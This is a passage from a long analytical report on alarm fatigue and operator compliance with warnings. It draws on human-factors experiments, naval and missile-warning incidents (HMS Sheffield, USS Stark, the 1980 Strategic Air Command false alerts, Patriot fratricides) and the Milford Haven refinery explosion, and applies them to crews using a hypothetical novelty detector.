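The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is refraining from action while it is silent. In Meyer's theory, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms would therefore reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. With a novelty detector, a crew complies by rechecking the classifier's label after a flag, and relies by accepting the label when no flag appears.

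Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students in four groups of eight. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm to help them, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm prone to false alarms, and one had an alarm prone to misses.

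| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average time to respond when a true alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Miss-prone alarm | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |
| False-alarm-prone alarm | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| No alarm | – | – | – | 0.91 s (same failures, no alarm) |

As Meyer's theory predicts, misses did not reduce students' compliance with alarms. False alarms made students take four times as long to respond to true alarms. Students who got false alarms were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid.

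The false alarms also seem to have reduced reliance, which the theory doesn't predict. Before any alarm had sounded in a trial, students with the false-alarm-prone aid had an average steering error of 243, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect aid or no aid. The false-alarm group was apparently watching the gauge when it could have trusted the aid's silence. The miss-prone group's error was 182, and the difference between these two groups could easily be chance because the groups were so small.

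This second effect may not carry over to a warning centre. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and Dixon and colleagues suggest that so many interruptions may themselves have been disruptive. But a usable novelty detector would rarely sound. Dixon and colleagues also suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to think of the whole system as error-prone, which could happen in a warning centre too.

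People can perform better with more false alarms if the system also misses less. In Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots did a steering task while a display warned them about nearby aircraft. Lowering the alert threshold between two experiments cut missed conflicts from 10 to 4 per 80 aircraft and raised false alerts from 10 to 16. The pilots complied less with the alerts but steered better, presumably because they spent less time watching for conflicts that the system had missed. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms are worth accepting when misses have serious consequences. However, 72% of the alerts were true at the lower threshold, compared with 56% for the false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment.

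A warning crew would learn about false flags from experience, but almost nothing about misses. Each investigation of a false flag reveals the error, but when the detector misses something harmless, usually nobody finds out. Participants in experiments do learn of misses, and they react strongly. In one experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people checked hardly any of the system's "all clear" signals when 98% were correct, but about 40% of them when 93% were correct. Without such feedback, a warning crew would decide how far to trust the detector's silence mostly from what the engineers had said about it.

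### When people can check

Alarm validity information is anything an operator can use to check whether an alarm is true. Smoke detectors in remote places provide none, but missile-warning crews have had a good deal of it, since they can call the sensor site and wait for data from a second kind of sensor.

Manzey and colleagues tested how the share of alarms that are true affects people's responses, in four experiments with 256 people in all. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, calculating orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were bad, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Each person worked with one of these levels and practised on 100 containers first.

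| Experiment | People | Time for a check | Other tasks | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | 1 | Acted on about 16% of alarms |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 s | 1 | Checked almost every alarm |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 s | 1 | Still checked most alarms |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2 | 2 | Ignored most alarms |

In the first experiment, 35 people worked with alarms that were true half the time or less. Of these, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and 3 responded to nearly all. This cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, where people could check whether an alarm was true. Nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms at any of the five levels of reliability. People made better decisions when the alarms were unreliable, with 98% correct when 10% of alarms were true and 87% correct when 90% were. This was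 because they checked the unreliable alarms and trusted the reliable ones without checking.

Lengthening a check from eight seconds to fourteen made little difference to how often people checked alarms. Adding a second extra task had a larger effect. With that task, people ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, and 3 of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, people still checked most of them. This suggests that a warning centre crew's other duties matter more than a few seconds' difference in the length of a check, although a real check would take minutes.

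The check in these experiments was always right, but a crew can't expect the same of a radar check. The missile may not yet be within the radar's coverage, so an empty scope doesn't prove that the satellite was wrong.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that people ignored more alarms even though they could check them. In the experiment, 125 students steered a cursor while also searching drone photographs. Between 18% and 67% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. The students could see only one task at a time, so every check interrupted the steering. In the group with the least reliable alarms, the share ignored rose from 8% in the first quarter of the session to 36% in the last.

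But as people ignored more alarms, the main drop was in how often they obeyed without checking. In that group, the share of alarms obeyed unchecked fell from 26% to 6%, while the share checked fell only from 66% to 59%. The group whose alarms were 33% true changed in a similar way. So people who discover that an alarm is usually false may first stop obeying it blindly, which is sensible.

Schuler also combined 22 earlier studies in which people did two tasks at once. On average, when the share of true alarms was 10 percentage points higher, people obeyed without checking about 7 points more often and checked about 5 points less often. By these estimates, the two responses are equally common when about 70% of alarms are true, and below that people are more likely to check. The estimate for checking comes from only three studies, so the 70% figure is rough. A warning centre would be well below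 it in any case, since only about 7% of the flags in the NORAD example concerned something unfamiliar.

Telling people how reliable an alarm is may help a little. Schuler found that people who had this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to work it out. The wording probably matters too. In a 1998 study he summarises, 48 physicians estimated how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. By the same logic, a crew should understand "1 flag in 15 is correct" more easily than a false-positive rate and a base rate.

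Graded alarms, which indicate how certain a detection is, have a mixed record. In a study by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots did no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which graded alarms improved decisions, but only when people had no other information.

### Intrusion alarms that were 50% or 86% false

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) studied this question in computer security. Volunteers from a university played junior analysts and judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time available. They had a guide to telling real intrusions from harmless causes, such as a private network that disguises the user's location. Half of the alarms were false for 25 of the volunteers, and 86% (43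 of the 50) were false for another 26.

The typical analyst caught about the same share of true alarms in both groups, with medians of 83% and 86%. The averages were 78% and 69%, a difference that could be chance. The test was weak because analysts in the second group had only seven true alarms to find, so each miss lowered an analyst's score by 14 percentage points.

Precision, the share of an analyst's reported intrusions that were real, had a median of 80% in the first group and 33% in the second. Nearly all of this drop results from the smaller share of true alarms in the second group, though the paper treats it as a decline in performance. The average analyst in the first group reported 78% of the true alarms and, judging from the precision, about 20% of the false ones. At the same rates, an analyst who faced 7 true and 43 false alarms would report 5.5 true and 8.4 false, for a precision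 of 39%, close to the second group's actual average of 42%. Analysts in the two groups also classified about the same share of all 50 alarms correctly, 75% and 76%.

Analysts in the group with more false alarms performed no worse but took longer, about 21 seconds per alarm instead of 16. This is similar to the second and third chemical-plant experiments, where people who could check bad alarms kept checking them and took longer as a result. If false alarms are harder to judge, that may account for some of the extra time.

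### When ignoring an alarm is rational

Some researchers argue that people who ignore alarms that are usually false are behaving sensibly. In the first chemical-plant experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true, and the penalty was the same for ignoring a true alarm as for responding to a false one. Ignoring every alarm was therefore the best policy whenever fewer than half were true, and it left more time for the other task.

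Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, asked 56 people how many alarms they thought were true and how much they trusted the alarms. Their estimates of how many were true predicted how often they responded, with a correlation of 0.65, and trust did not explain the link. Wiczorek and Manzey took this as a sign that people were calculating whether to respond rather than acting out of distrust.

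This evidence is fairly weak. The 56 participants match those in the first chemical-plant experiment in number, sex and average age, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same people. The trust ratings were also odd, lowest when half the alarms were true and somewhat higher when only 10% were. Some people may have been rating how predictable the alarm was, since an alarm that is nearly always wrong is quite predictable.

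Whether ignoring is rational depends on the costs. Let $V$ be the share of alarms that are true, $M$ the cost of missing a true one, $F$ the cost of acting on a false one and $K$ the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. The expected cost per alarm is $VM$ for ignoring it, $(1-V)F$ for acting without a check and $K$ for checking. Checking is cheapest when

$$\frac{K}{M} < V < 1 - \frac{K}{F}$$

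The best choice is to ignore the alarm below this range and to act at once above it. If checks are so burdensome that the range is empty, the best choice is to ignore the alarm when $VM$ is less than $(1-V)F$ and to act otherwise. Schuler gives an equivalent rule, which he credits to his supervisor, Jessie Yang.

In Schuler's own experiment, students earned 5 points for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, but they scored an average of 3.97 fewer steering points on trials in which they checked. This puts the lower limit for checking at 79% and the upper limit at 21%, so checking was never worthwhile. To score the most points, students for whom 18% of alarms were true should have ignored them all, but they were still checking 59% at the end.

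In the chemical-plant experiments, ignoring the least reliable alarms would have scored about as well as checking them, or slightly better. In that condition, about 4 of the 42 alarms in each 13-minute block were true, and ignoring them all would have lost 16 points compared with perfect decisions. People who could check alarms completed about 14 fewer orders per block than people who couldn't, which lost them 21 points. That figure is an average over the three conditions with the least reliable alarms, so the comparison is rough. When 30% of alarms were true, ignoring them would have lost about 56 points, so checking was clearly right. Manzey and colleagues call the habit of checking very unreliable alarms "over-checking". They found that people would accept a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm but not a 10% risk of ignoring a true one, even though both errors carried the same penalty.

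The trade-off is very different at a warning centre. The example detector at NORAD's pace raised 27.5 flags a year. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, about 1 in 3,000 of those flags would mark one. If a check takes the crew ten minutes, ignoring every flag would save less than five hours a year. The crew would spend about 500 hours on checks for each flag that marked an attack, so ignoring the flags is rational only if the harm that a check could prevent in a real attack is worth less than those 500 hours.

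The check might not be worthwhile if it could not change the outcome, for example because radars would settle the matter before the crew had finished. But even if it changed the outcome only once in a thousand attacks, most people would still want it, because they would be weighing the harm of a mishandled nuclear attack against about 60 years of one crew's work.

The same formula gives a strong reason not to act on an unchecked flag. Because 2,999 of every 3,000 flags mark no attack, acting at once makes sense only for precautions that are less burdensome than a check. A crew is therefore right to treat a flag as very weak evidence of war, but it would be wrong to skip the check for that reason.

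Operators can also have no option but to ignore alarms. If a detector made one judgement per second with a false-positive rate of 1%, investigating each false alarm for ten minutes would keep six crews busy round the clock. Operators at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994 faced more alarms than they could work through. In such cases it is reasonable for operators to ignore alarms, and the fault lies with whoever set the alarms.

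Every check takes effort and interrupts the crew, while almost all of the harm from a missed attack would fall on other people. A tired operator could therefore rationally decide to skip a check that the commander would want done.

The strongest objection to calling the cry-wolf effect rational is that crews may discount alarms out of habit and fail to adjust when circumstances change. In a crisis, a flag could be 50 times as likely to mark an attack as in calm times, and a crew that was calculating the odds would take it more seriously. The chemical-plant, gauge and drone-photograph experiments can't show whether people adjust in this way, because each participant's alarms kept the same reliability throughout.

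### Where the cry-wolf effect is weak or absent

Air traffic control provides the best field evidence against a general cry-wolf effect. Controllers receive conflict alerts when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts, 47% of which were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones, respond late or let aircraft get too close.

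One possible explanation is that the controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and often changed a flight path before the alert sounded, so they learned little from it and had no need to trust it. Another is that more than half of the alerts were true. Getty and colleagues saw no clear slowing even when only 39% were true, so the result is compatible with a cry-wolf effect that begins when alarms become much less reliable.

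Many real alarms are much less reliable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisance alerts. They based this estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't be used to test whether controllers were wrong to ignore the alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports 315 conflict alerts in 11 months at one West African centre. Experts judged 313 of them false. Of the field records here, this one has the share of false alarms closest to what a warning centre would see.

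Experiments with drivers have given conflicting results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were reliable. The paper cites simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance, and others in which they made no difference. In one cited study, false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had stopped depending on the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

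A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff who did not rely on their record system's poor alerts felt no fatigue from them. A warning crew might likewise ignore the novelty flags and still judge the classifier's labels well. The detector's errors would then not affect the crew, but the detector would be useless.

Most hospital research reports harm. A 2025 review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, links alarm fatigue to mistrust, slow responses and staff who turn alarms down or off. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive ones and 4 found mixed ones. In a study cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing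 or ignoring alarms.

Nurses' accounts of their own habits don't measure how many true alarms they miss, and a ward can be much noisier than a warning centre. The hospital studies are better evidence that people under a constant load of alarms look for ways to get rid of them, which an experiment can't detect if participants have no way to turn the alarms off.

The studies suggest that a cry-wolf effect is most likely when alarms are mostly false, people are busy and they have no quick way to check. A warning crew would have very unreliable alarms but good ways to check them and, on most nights, probably enough time to do so. Based on the laboratory results, the crew would be more likely to check alarms dutifully but slowly than to neglect them.

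### From an hour in the laboratory to years on watch

That prediction is a long extrapolation. In the chemical-plant condition with the worst alarms, a true alarm came about every three minutes. At a warning centre, the example detector would flag a real attack about once a century. Someone who checks 40 alarms and finds four real problems has a reason to keep checking, but a warning crew could check every flag for a whole career and never find an attack.

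The rarity of real threats may itself make people worse at recognising them. The intrusion-alarm paper cites an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people were worse at spotting malicious emails when these were rare, though the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. In another experiment it cites, people who had trained on a set of alarms of which 52% were real later did better on a new set than people who had trained on one with 12% real alarms. If the same is true of warning crews, exercises with simulated attacks could provide some of the practice they don't get in peacetime.

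The example detector would also raise alarms far less often than the chemical-plant experiment did. If five crews shared its 27.5 flags a year, each would see one about every nine or ten weeks. A participant in the experiment met more alarms in 13 minutes than one of these crews would in seven years. That may be too few for anyone to learn distrust from experience, and a new operator would more likely pick it up from colleagues. A crew might also forget how to investigate flags it saw so rarely. With the Space Force's 78,000 potential missile events a year and a false-positive rate of 1%, each of the five crews would see about three flags a week, which is enough to form a habit.

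What a crew learns also depends on whether it treats flags as warnings of attack or as signs that the classifier may not be able to handle the input. In the NORAD example, about 1 flag in 15 is correct in the second sense, which is close to the accuracy of the worst alarms in the chemical-plant experiments. Participants in those experiments kept checking the alarms as long as they weren't too busy.

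Warning crews might respond to alarms better or worse than the participants, who were mostly students playing for a few euros or dollars with no lives at stake. Crews have training, written procedures and supervisors, which should make them more careful. But they also work long, quiet shifts for years, and a mistaken warning could have consequences far worse than a lost bonus. Warships provide better evidence of how people behave when lives are at stake. HMS Invincible's staff dismissed a warning in 1982, and USS Stark's crew had silenced an alarm in 1987.

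## Air-defence crews who discounted or silenced warnings

Official records describe three episodes in which military crews had reason to doubt a warning: aboard HMS Invincible in 1982, aboard USS Stark in 1987 and at Strategic Air Command in June 1980. None of these crews had a novelty detector, and their warnings came from radars, radio receivers and computer displays. The British ships probably lost several minutes of warning because of earlier false alarms, but other failures did more to leave HMS Sheffield and Stark undefended. At Strategic Air Command, crews acted on every false alarm that lasted more than a few seconds.

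### HMS Invincible and HMS Sheffield, 4 May 1982

During the Falklands War, a British task force kept three destroyers, including HMS Sheffield and HMS Glasgow, to the west of its main body as an air-defence screen. The aircraft carrier HMS Invincible coordinated the force's air defence. On 4 May two Argentine jets, each carrying an Exocet anti-ship missile, approached at very low altitude. One missile hit Sheffield, killing 20 of the crew.

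Hansard (2000), the record of the British parliament, contains a defence minister's timeline of the attack. About 13 minutes before the impact, Invincible detected a contact some 180 miles away that was consistent with the attacking aircraft. The force had seen many spurious radar contacts over the previous few days, and Invincible's staff judged this one spurious too. Six minutes before the impact, Glasgow picked up the jets' radar transmissions, which the minister called the first certain sign of an attack. Glasgow alerted the other ships, giving Sheffield five minutes' warning.

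In an earlier answer (Hansard, 1986), another minister said that Glasgow was the first to detect signs of the attack. The two answers are compatible if the earlier one counted only signs that somebody believed. The 13 minutes and the 180 miles are probably approximate, because Sheffield was about 18 miles west of the main body and the attackers would have had to average almost 750 miles an hour to reach it in that time. That is slightly more than the jets' top speed at low level.

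Neither minister said how many spurious contacts there had been, so it is impossible to work out how likely this one was to be real. The staff may have made a reasonable guess that was wrong. The attackers flew so low that ships' radars detected them only briefly, which made them look like a radar fault. A persistence rule might also have discarded them.

Invincible's staff doubted Glasgow's warning too. They sent patrolling fighters to investigate and, when the fighters found nothing, declared the contacts false and did not raise the alert level.

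Sheffield's crew did very little in their five minutes. The navy's board of inquiry reported within weeks, but its findings stayed secret for decades. MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006) reports the release of a heavily redacted version, and the full report became public in 2017. Beedall's *Peace and the Royal Navy* summarises the board's criticisms. The captain was a submariner, his second in command was a helicopter pilot, and neither was in the operations room. The anti-air warfare officer was having coffee, and his assistant had gone to the toilet. The remaining officer failed to react to Glasgow's warning, partly through inexperience but, the board wrote, "more importantly from inadequacy". When the missiles came into view, officers on the bridge were "mesmerised" and did not warn the crew.

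The board thought quick and correct reactions might have defeated the attack. It found two officers negligent, but according to Hansard (2001) the fleet's commander decided in September 1982 not to discipline anyone.

The force lost about seven minutes, the time between Invincible's detection and Glasgow's, because the first contact was disbelieved. Those minutes probably would not have saved Sheffield, since its crew did little with the five minutes they had. But an alert 13 minutes before impact might have brought the missing officers back to the operations room.

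False alarms may also have weakened Sheffield's response to Glasgow's warning. According to the 1986 answer, the spurious contacts of previous days contributed to doubts about whether the new ones were valid. Sheffield's officers had also come to think the Exocet threat overrated. But Glasgow, in the same force, had presumably seen or heard of the same spurious contacts and still went to action stations at once. One difference is that Glasgow's crew had detected the jets with their own equipment. Sheffield's satellite transmitter was interfering with its receiver, so its crew could not pick up the same signals and had only Glasgow's report.

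Both ministers mentioned the spurious contacts but not the officers who were out of the room, so anyone who relied on their answers alone would blame the false alarms too much.

### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

Five years later, during the Iran-Iraq war, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocets at USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake. The attack killed 37 sailors. The ship's SLQ-32 electronic receiver monitored for radar signals from hostile aircraft and missiles, and could sound an alarm when it identified an incoming missile. The main operator had switched the sound off because, he said later, the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals.

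An account published by the U.S. Naval Institute gives the sequence of events in local time, with distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:00 | A US radar aircraft warns Stark that an Iraqi Mirage is approaching. |
| 20:58 | Stark's own radar picks up the Mirage, 70 miles away. |
| 21:02 | The Mirage's radar locks on to Stark for several seconds. |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to radio a warning to the pilot. The officer in charge of the operations room tells him to wait. |
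| 21:05 | The Mirage turns towards Stark at 32.5 miles. The operations room misses the turn. |
| 21:07 | The Mirage fires its first missile from 22.5 miles. A lookout sees the launch, but it is first identified as a contact on the surface. |
| 21:08 | Stark radios the pilot. The Mirage locks on again and fires its second missile. |
| 21:09 | The lookout reports an incoming missile, but nobody tells the officer in charge. The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later. |

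The alarm might not have sounded even if the operator had left it on. Neither of the ship's two SLQ-32 operators saw the missile-warning symbol on the screen, and electronic warfare specialists cited by the U.S. Naval Institute say it is extremely hard to mistake. *Electronic Warfare* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, records the crew's statement that the system detected the aircraft but did not identify the missiles. The auditors found that the Navy had kept buying the SLQ-32 although tests in 1976 showed serious flaws, and that tests completed in 1982 showed that the attempted fixes had not worked.

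The system identified radars by comparing their signals with a software library, much as a classifier compares an input with what it has learned. The library included the Exocet, but its entry may have been flawed or out of date. If so, a novelty detector might have helped by flagging a signal that matched nothing in the library, but it would also have flagged any other unfamiliar radar in a crowded Gulf.

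A working alarm would also have come late. An Exocet switches on its radar only for the last part of its flight, so the SLQ-32 could not have identified the missile until less than a minute before it hit. Even so, the warning might have been useful. According to the Naval Institute's account, chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar, could have been effective within seconds if the launchers had been fully armed, and the second missile caused the casualties.

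The operator's explanation is the only evidence that false alarms led him to silence the warning, and he had a motive to blame the equipment. But his explanation is plausible, because the system had a long record of faults and hospital staff also turn down alarms that sound too often.

The crew had plenty of other evidence. They had known about the Mirage for more than an hour, its radar had locked on to them twice, and a lookout had seen a missile. The ship was also badly prepared. Its chaff launchers were unarmed, its machine guns were unloaded, and only one person was operating a weapons console. The Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, was off until the last minute or so. The Navy's investigation concluded that the captain had not provided "combat-oriented leadership". The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that he and the officer in charge of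 the operations room were both reprimanded and left the Navy.

Iraqi aircraft flew past American warships every day without attacking them, and this different kind of false alarm may have mattered more than the SLQ-32's. The aircraft had flown 330 missions of this type in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. By the rule of three, 330 missions without an attack on an American warship put the upper bound on the chance of one at about 0.9% per mission, if every mission gave an opportunity to attack. Radar aircraft crews labelled the jets "strike support" rather than hostile. The detections were correct, but crews had learned from them that an approaching Iraqi jet was nothing to worry about.

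A novelty detector would not have corrected this, because the Mirage's flight was a familiar input.

Three days earlier, another American crew used to the same traffic had responded differently when a Mirage approached their destroyer, USS Coontz. When the jet came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot for identification. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship so that its weapons could bear on the jet, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards them. The crew could take these precautions without believing that an attack was likely.

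Fear of a false alarm also affected how the crew used the Phalanx gun, Stark's last line of defence. The captain said the crew normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. This was a reasonable precaution in a busy area, but it meant a person had to recognise the threat before the gun could respond. Even in automatic mode, the gun might not have responded, because the missiles came in near the edge of the area it could cover.

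The silenced alarm was therefore probably a minor cause. If the sound had been on and the SLQ-32 had recognised the missile, the crew would have had perhaps half a minute to fire chaff from launchers they had not finished arming.

### Strategic Air Command, 3 and 6 June 1980

A faulty chip caused the false alerts of June 1980. NORAD's computers continuously sent the other command posts messages giving the number of attacking missiles as zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The events of 3 June can be reconstructed fairly exactly from Hart and Goldwater and from the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to President Carter. Times are counted from the first false display.

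- **0 minutes.** Strategic Air Command's screen shows two missiles launched from submarines. Within seconds the count jumps to 200. The duty staff call NORAD, where nobody sees any launches.
- **Under 2 minutes.** The duty controller orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. When the screen clears, the crews shut the engines down but stay on board.
- **6 minutes.** The screen shows 2,020 missiles, apparently detected by early-warning radars.
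- **12 minutes.** The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer there opens a Missile Display Conference. Soon afterwards the screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed.
- **32 minutes.** The threat assessment conference ends, and Strategic Air Command calls off its alert a minute later.

Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data was wrong. No satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. The defence secretary told Carter that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensors' own reports, shown on the same display boards, were blank.

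The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference procedures required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that North America was not under attack.

The error recurred three days later, even though engineers had installed software after the first alert to catch a repeat. The screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,000 missiles, and crews again started their engines. This time the Pentagon opened a display conference after two minutes, NORAD reported at once that it had no confidence in the data, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. An earlier false display, on 28 May, had lasted only six seconds, and nobody had acted on it.

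The crews did not hesitate on 6 June, as might be expected if they had learned to ignore the alarm, probably because the decision was not left to their judgement. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any sign of missile attack, and starting the engines was a modest and reversible precaution. Hart and Goldwater called it prudent, because bombers on the ground would have only a few minutes to escape. Two alerts are too few to show how crews would have behaved after twenty.

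The defence secretary wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". The two senators judged that the controllers had handled the false data well, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that came after it. They noted an air of confusion even after officers had recognised the error, and doubted that checklists could cover every possible sequence of events.

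The sensors offered some protection against such a sequence. Data from the satellites and the radars facing the Atlantic and Pacific went directly to all four command posts, bypassing the faulty chip, so a real launch would have appeared on the boards that had been blank. But officers would have had to notice the change while looking for a computer fault. The alert on 3 June lasted 33 minutes, so a real attack could have begun and ended during it. An intercontinental missile's flight takes slightly less time than that, and the flight of a missile from a submarine close offshore takes about a third as long.

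After the alerts, the Air Force changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's message with the data coming directly from the sensors. *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper, gives a stricter version of the rule, under which Strategic Air Command would not put its forces on alert until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the direct data supported it. This rule would have prevented both engine starts. It could also delay the alert in a real attack, especially if the direct data was slow to arrive or its link had failed.

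### Patriot crews who fired on false labels

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air-defence system believed false alarms. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet returning to its base, and Patriot's software mistakenly classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

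The British board of inquiry, which published a summary in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, though the known threat from Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado met the definition as it descended. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. The battery also had poor communications because some of its equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had an incomplete picture of nearby air traffic.

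On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and offered a base-rate explanation for its errors. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near as many as 60 Patriot units, so the system had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, and even a very low error rate could produce a few disasters. The board recommended more human control over the system, which had operated largely automatically.

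The crew that shot down the Tornado had too little experience of false alarms to question one, whereas Invincible's staff had seen so many that they dismissed a contact that was probably real. Believing warnings more readily is therefore not a remedy for alarm fatigue if most warnings are false.

Both navies also shot down harmless aircraft soon after failing to stop an attack. In June 1982, a month after the loss of Sheffield, the destroyer HMS Cardiff mistook a British army helicopter for an Argentine transport and shot it down, killing the four soldiers on board. In July 1988, 14 months after the attack on Stark, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing 290 people. It would be understandable if the earlier losses had made crews quicker to fire, but two cases cannot show that they did.

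### What each crew could have checked

All of these crews had time for at least one check, though the result would have been much more reliable in some cases than in others.

| Crew | Time available | Possible check | How much the answer would have been worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Invincible | 13 minutes | Ask the destroyers to listen for aircraft radars, and send fighters to look | A sighting would have settled the matter. Finding nothing meant little, because the jets flew low and used their radars briefly. |
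| HMS Sheffield | 5 minutes | Stop the satellite transmission and listen for the jets' radars | The same, but it would at least have restored the ship's own receiver. |
| USS Stark | 7 minutes from the first lock-on | Radio the pilot, then point the fire-control radar at the jet | A reply or a turn away would have been reassuring. Silence would have justified arming the weapons. |
| Strategic Air Command | Under 2 minutes before the engine start | Compare the screen with data direct from the sensors | High, because the faulty chip could not affect that data. |
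| Patriot battery, Kuwait | About 1 minute | Keep tracking, and ask a neighbouring unit about friendly aircraft | Fairly high, because a descending jet would soon have stopped behaving like a missile. Waiting was dangerous if the missile was real. |

The difference between a strong and a weak check is easy to calculate. Suppose that Invincible's staff thought the contact had a 10% chance of being real, and that fighters would find a real low-flying attacker half the time. After a search that found nothing, the chance of an attack would still be

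$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5.3\%$$

If the fighters would have found a real attacker 99% of the time, the chance of a real attack would have fallen to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the fighters did miss the jets, so their failure to find anything was a poor reason to declare the contacts false. With a 5% chance of missiles arriving within minutes, the staff could still have raised the alert level and told the destroyers to get their officers back to the operations room.

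## Nuisance alarms in industrial control rooms

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have far more experience of unwanted alarms than any military warning centre. Their operators respond to alarms about temperatures, pressures and levels, often hundreds a day. Engineers there call an alarm a nuisance if it doesn't help the operator, even when it is correct. Many first took the problem seriously after a refinery explosion in Wales in 1994.

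### The Milford Haven explosion

The accident at Texaco's refinery near Milford Haven began with a thunderstorm on the morning of Sunday 24 July. Lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds, and later dips in power kept stopping pumps and coolers, according to *Lightning, United Kingdom, 1994* by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Operators shut down most of the plant after a fire but kept running the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

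A valve at the outlet of one of the unit's columns had stuck shut, though the control screen showed it open. Liquid kept flowing into the column and could leave only through the pressure-relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned waste gas. The drum that collected liquid on the way to the flare overfilled, and liquid entered a corroded pipe that was not designed to carry it. The pipe broke at a bend, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 13:23. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and more people would probably have been hurt on a weekday.

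The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. The control system had about 2,040 alarms, 87% of them high priority. As the explosion approached, a new alarm appeared every two to three seconds, and two operators received 275 in the last 10.7 minutes. Current guidance treats ten minutes for each alarm as normal, and at that rate the 275 alarms would have taken nearly 46 hours to handle.

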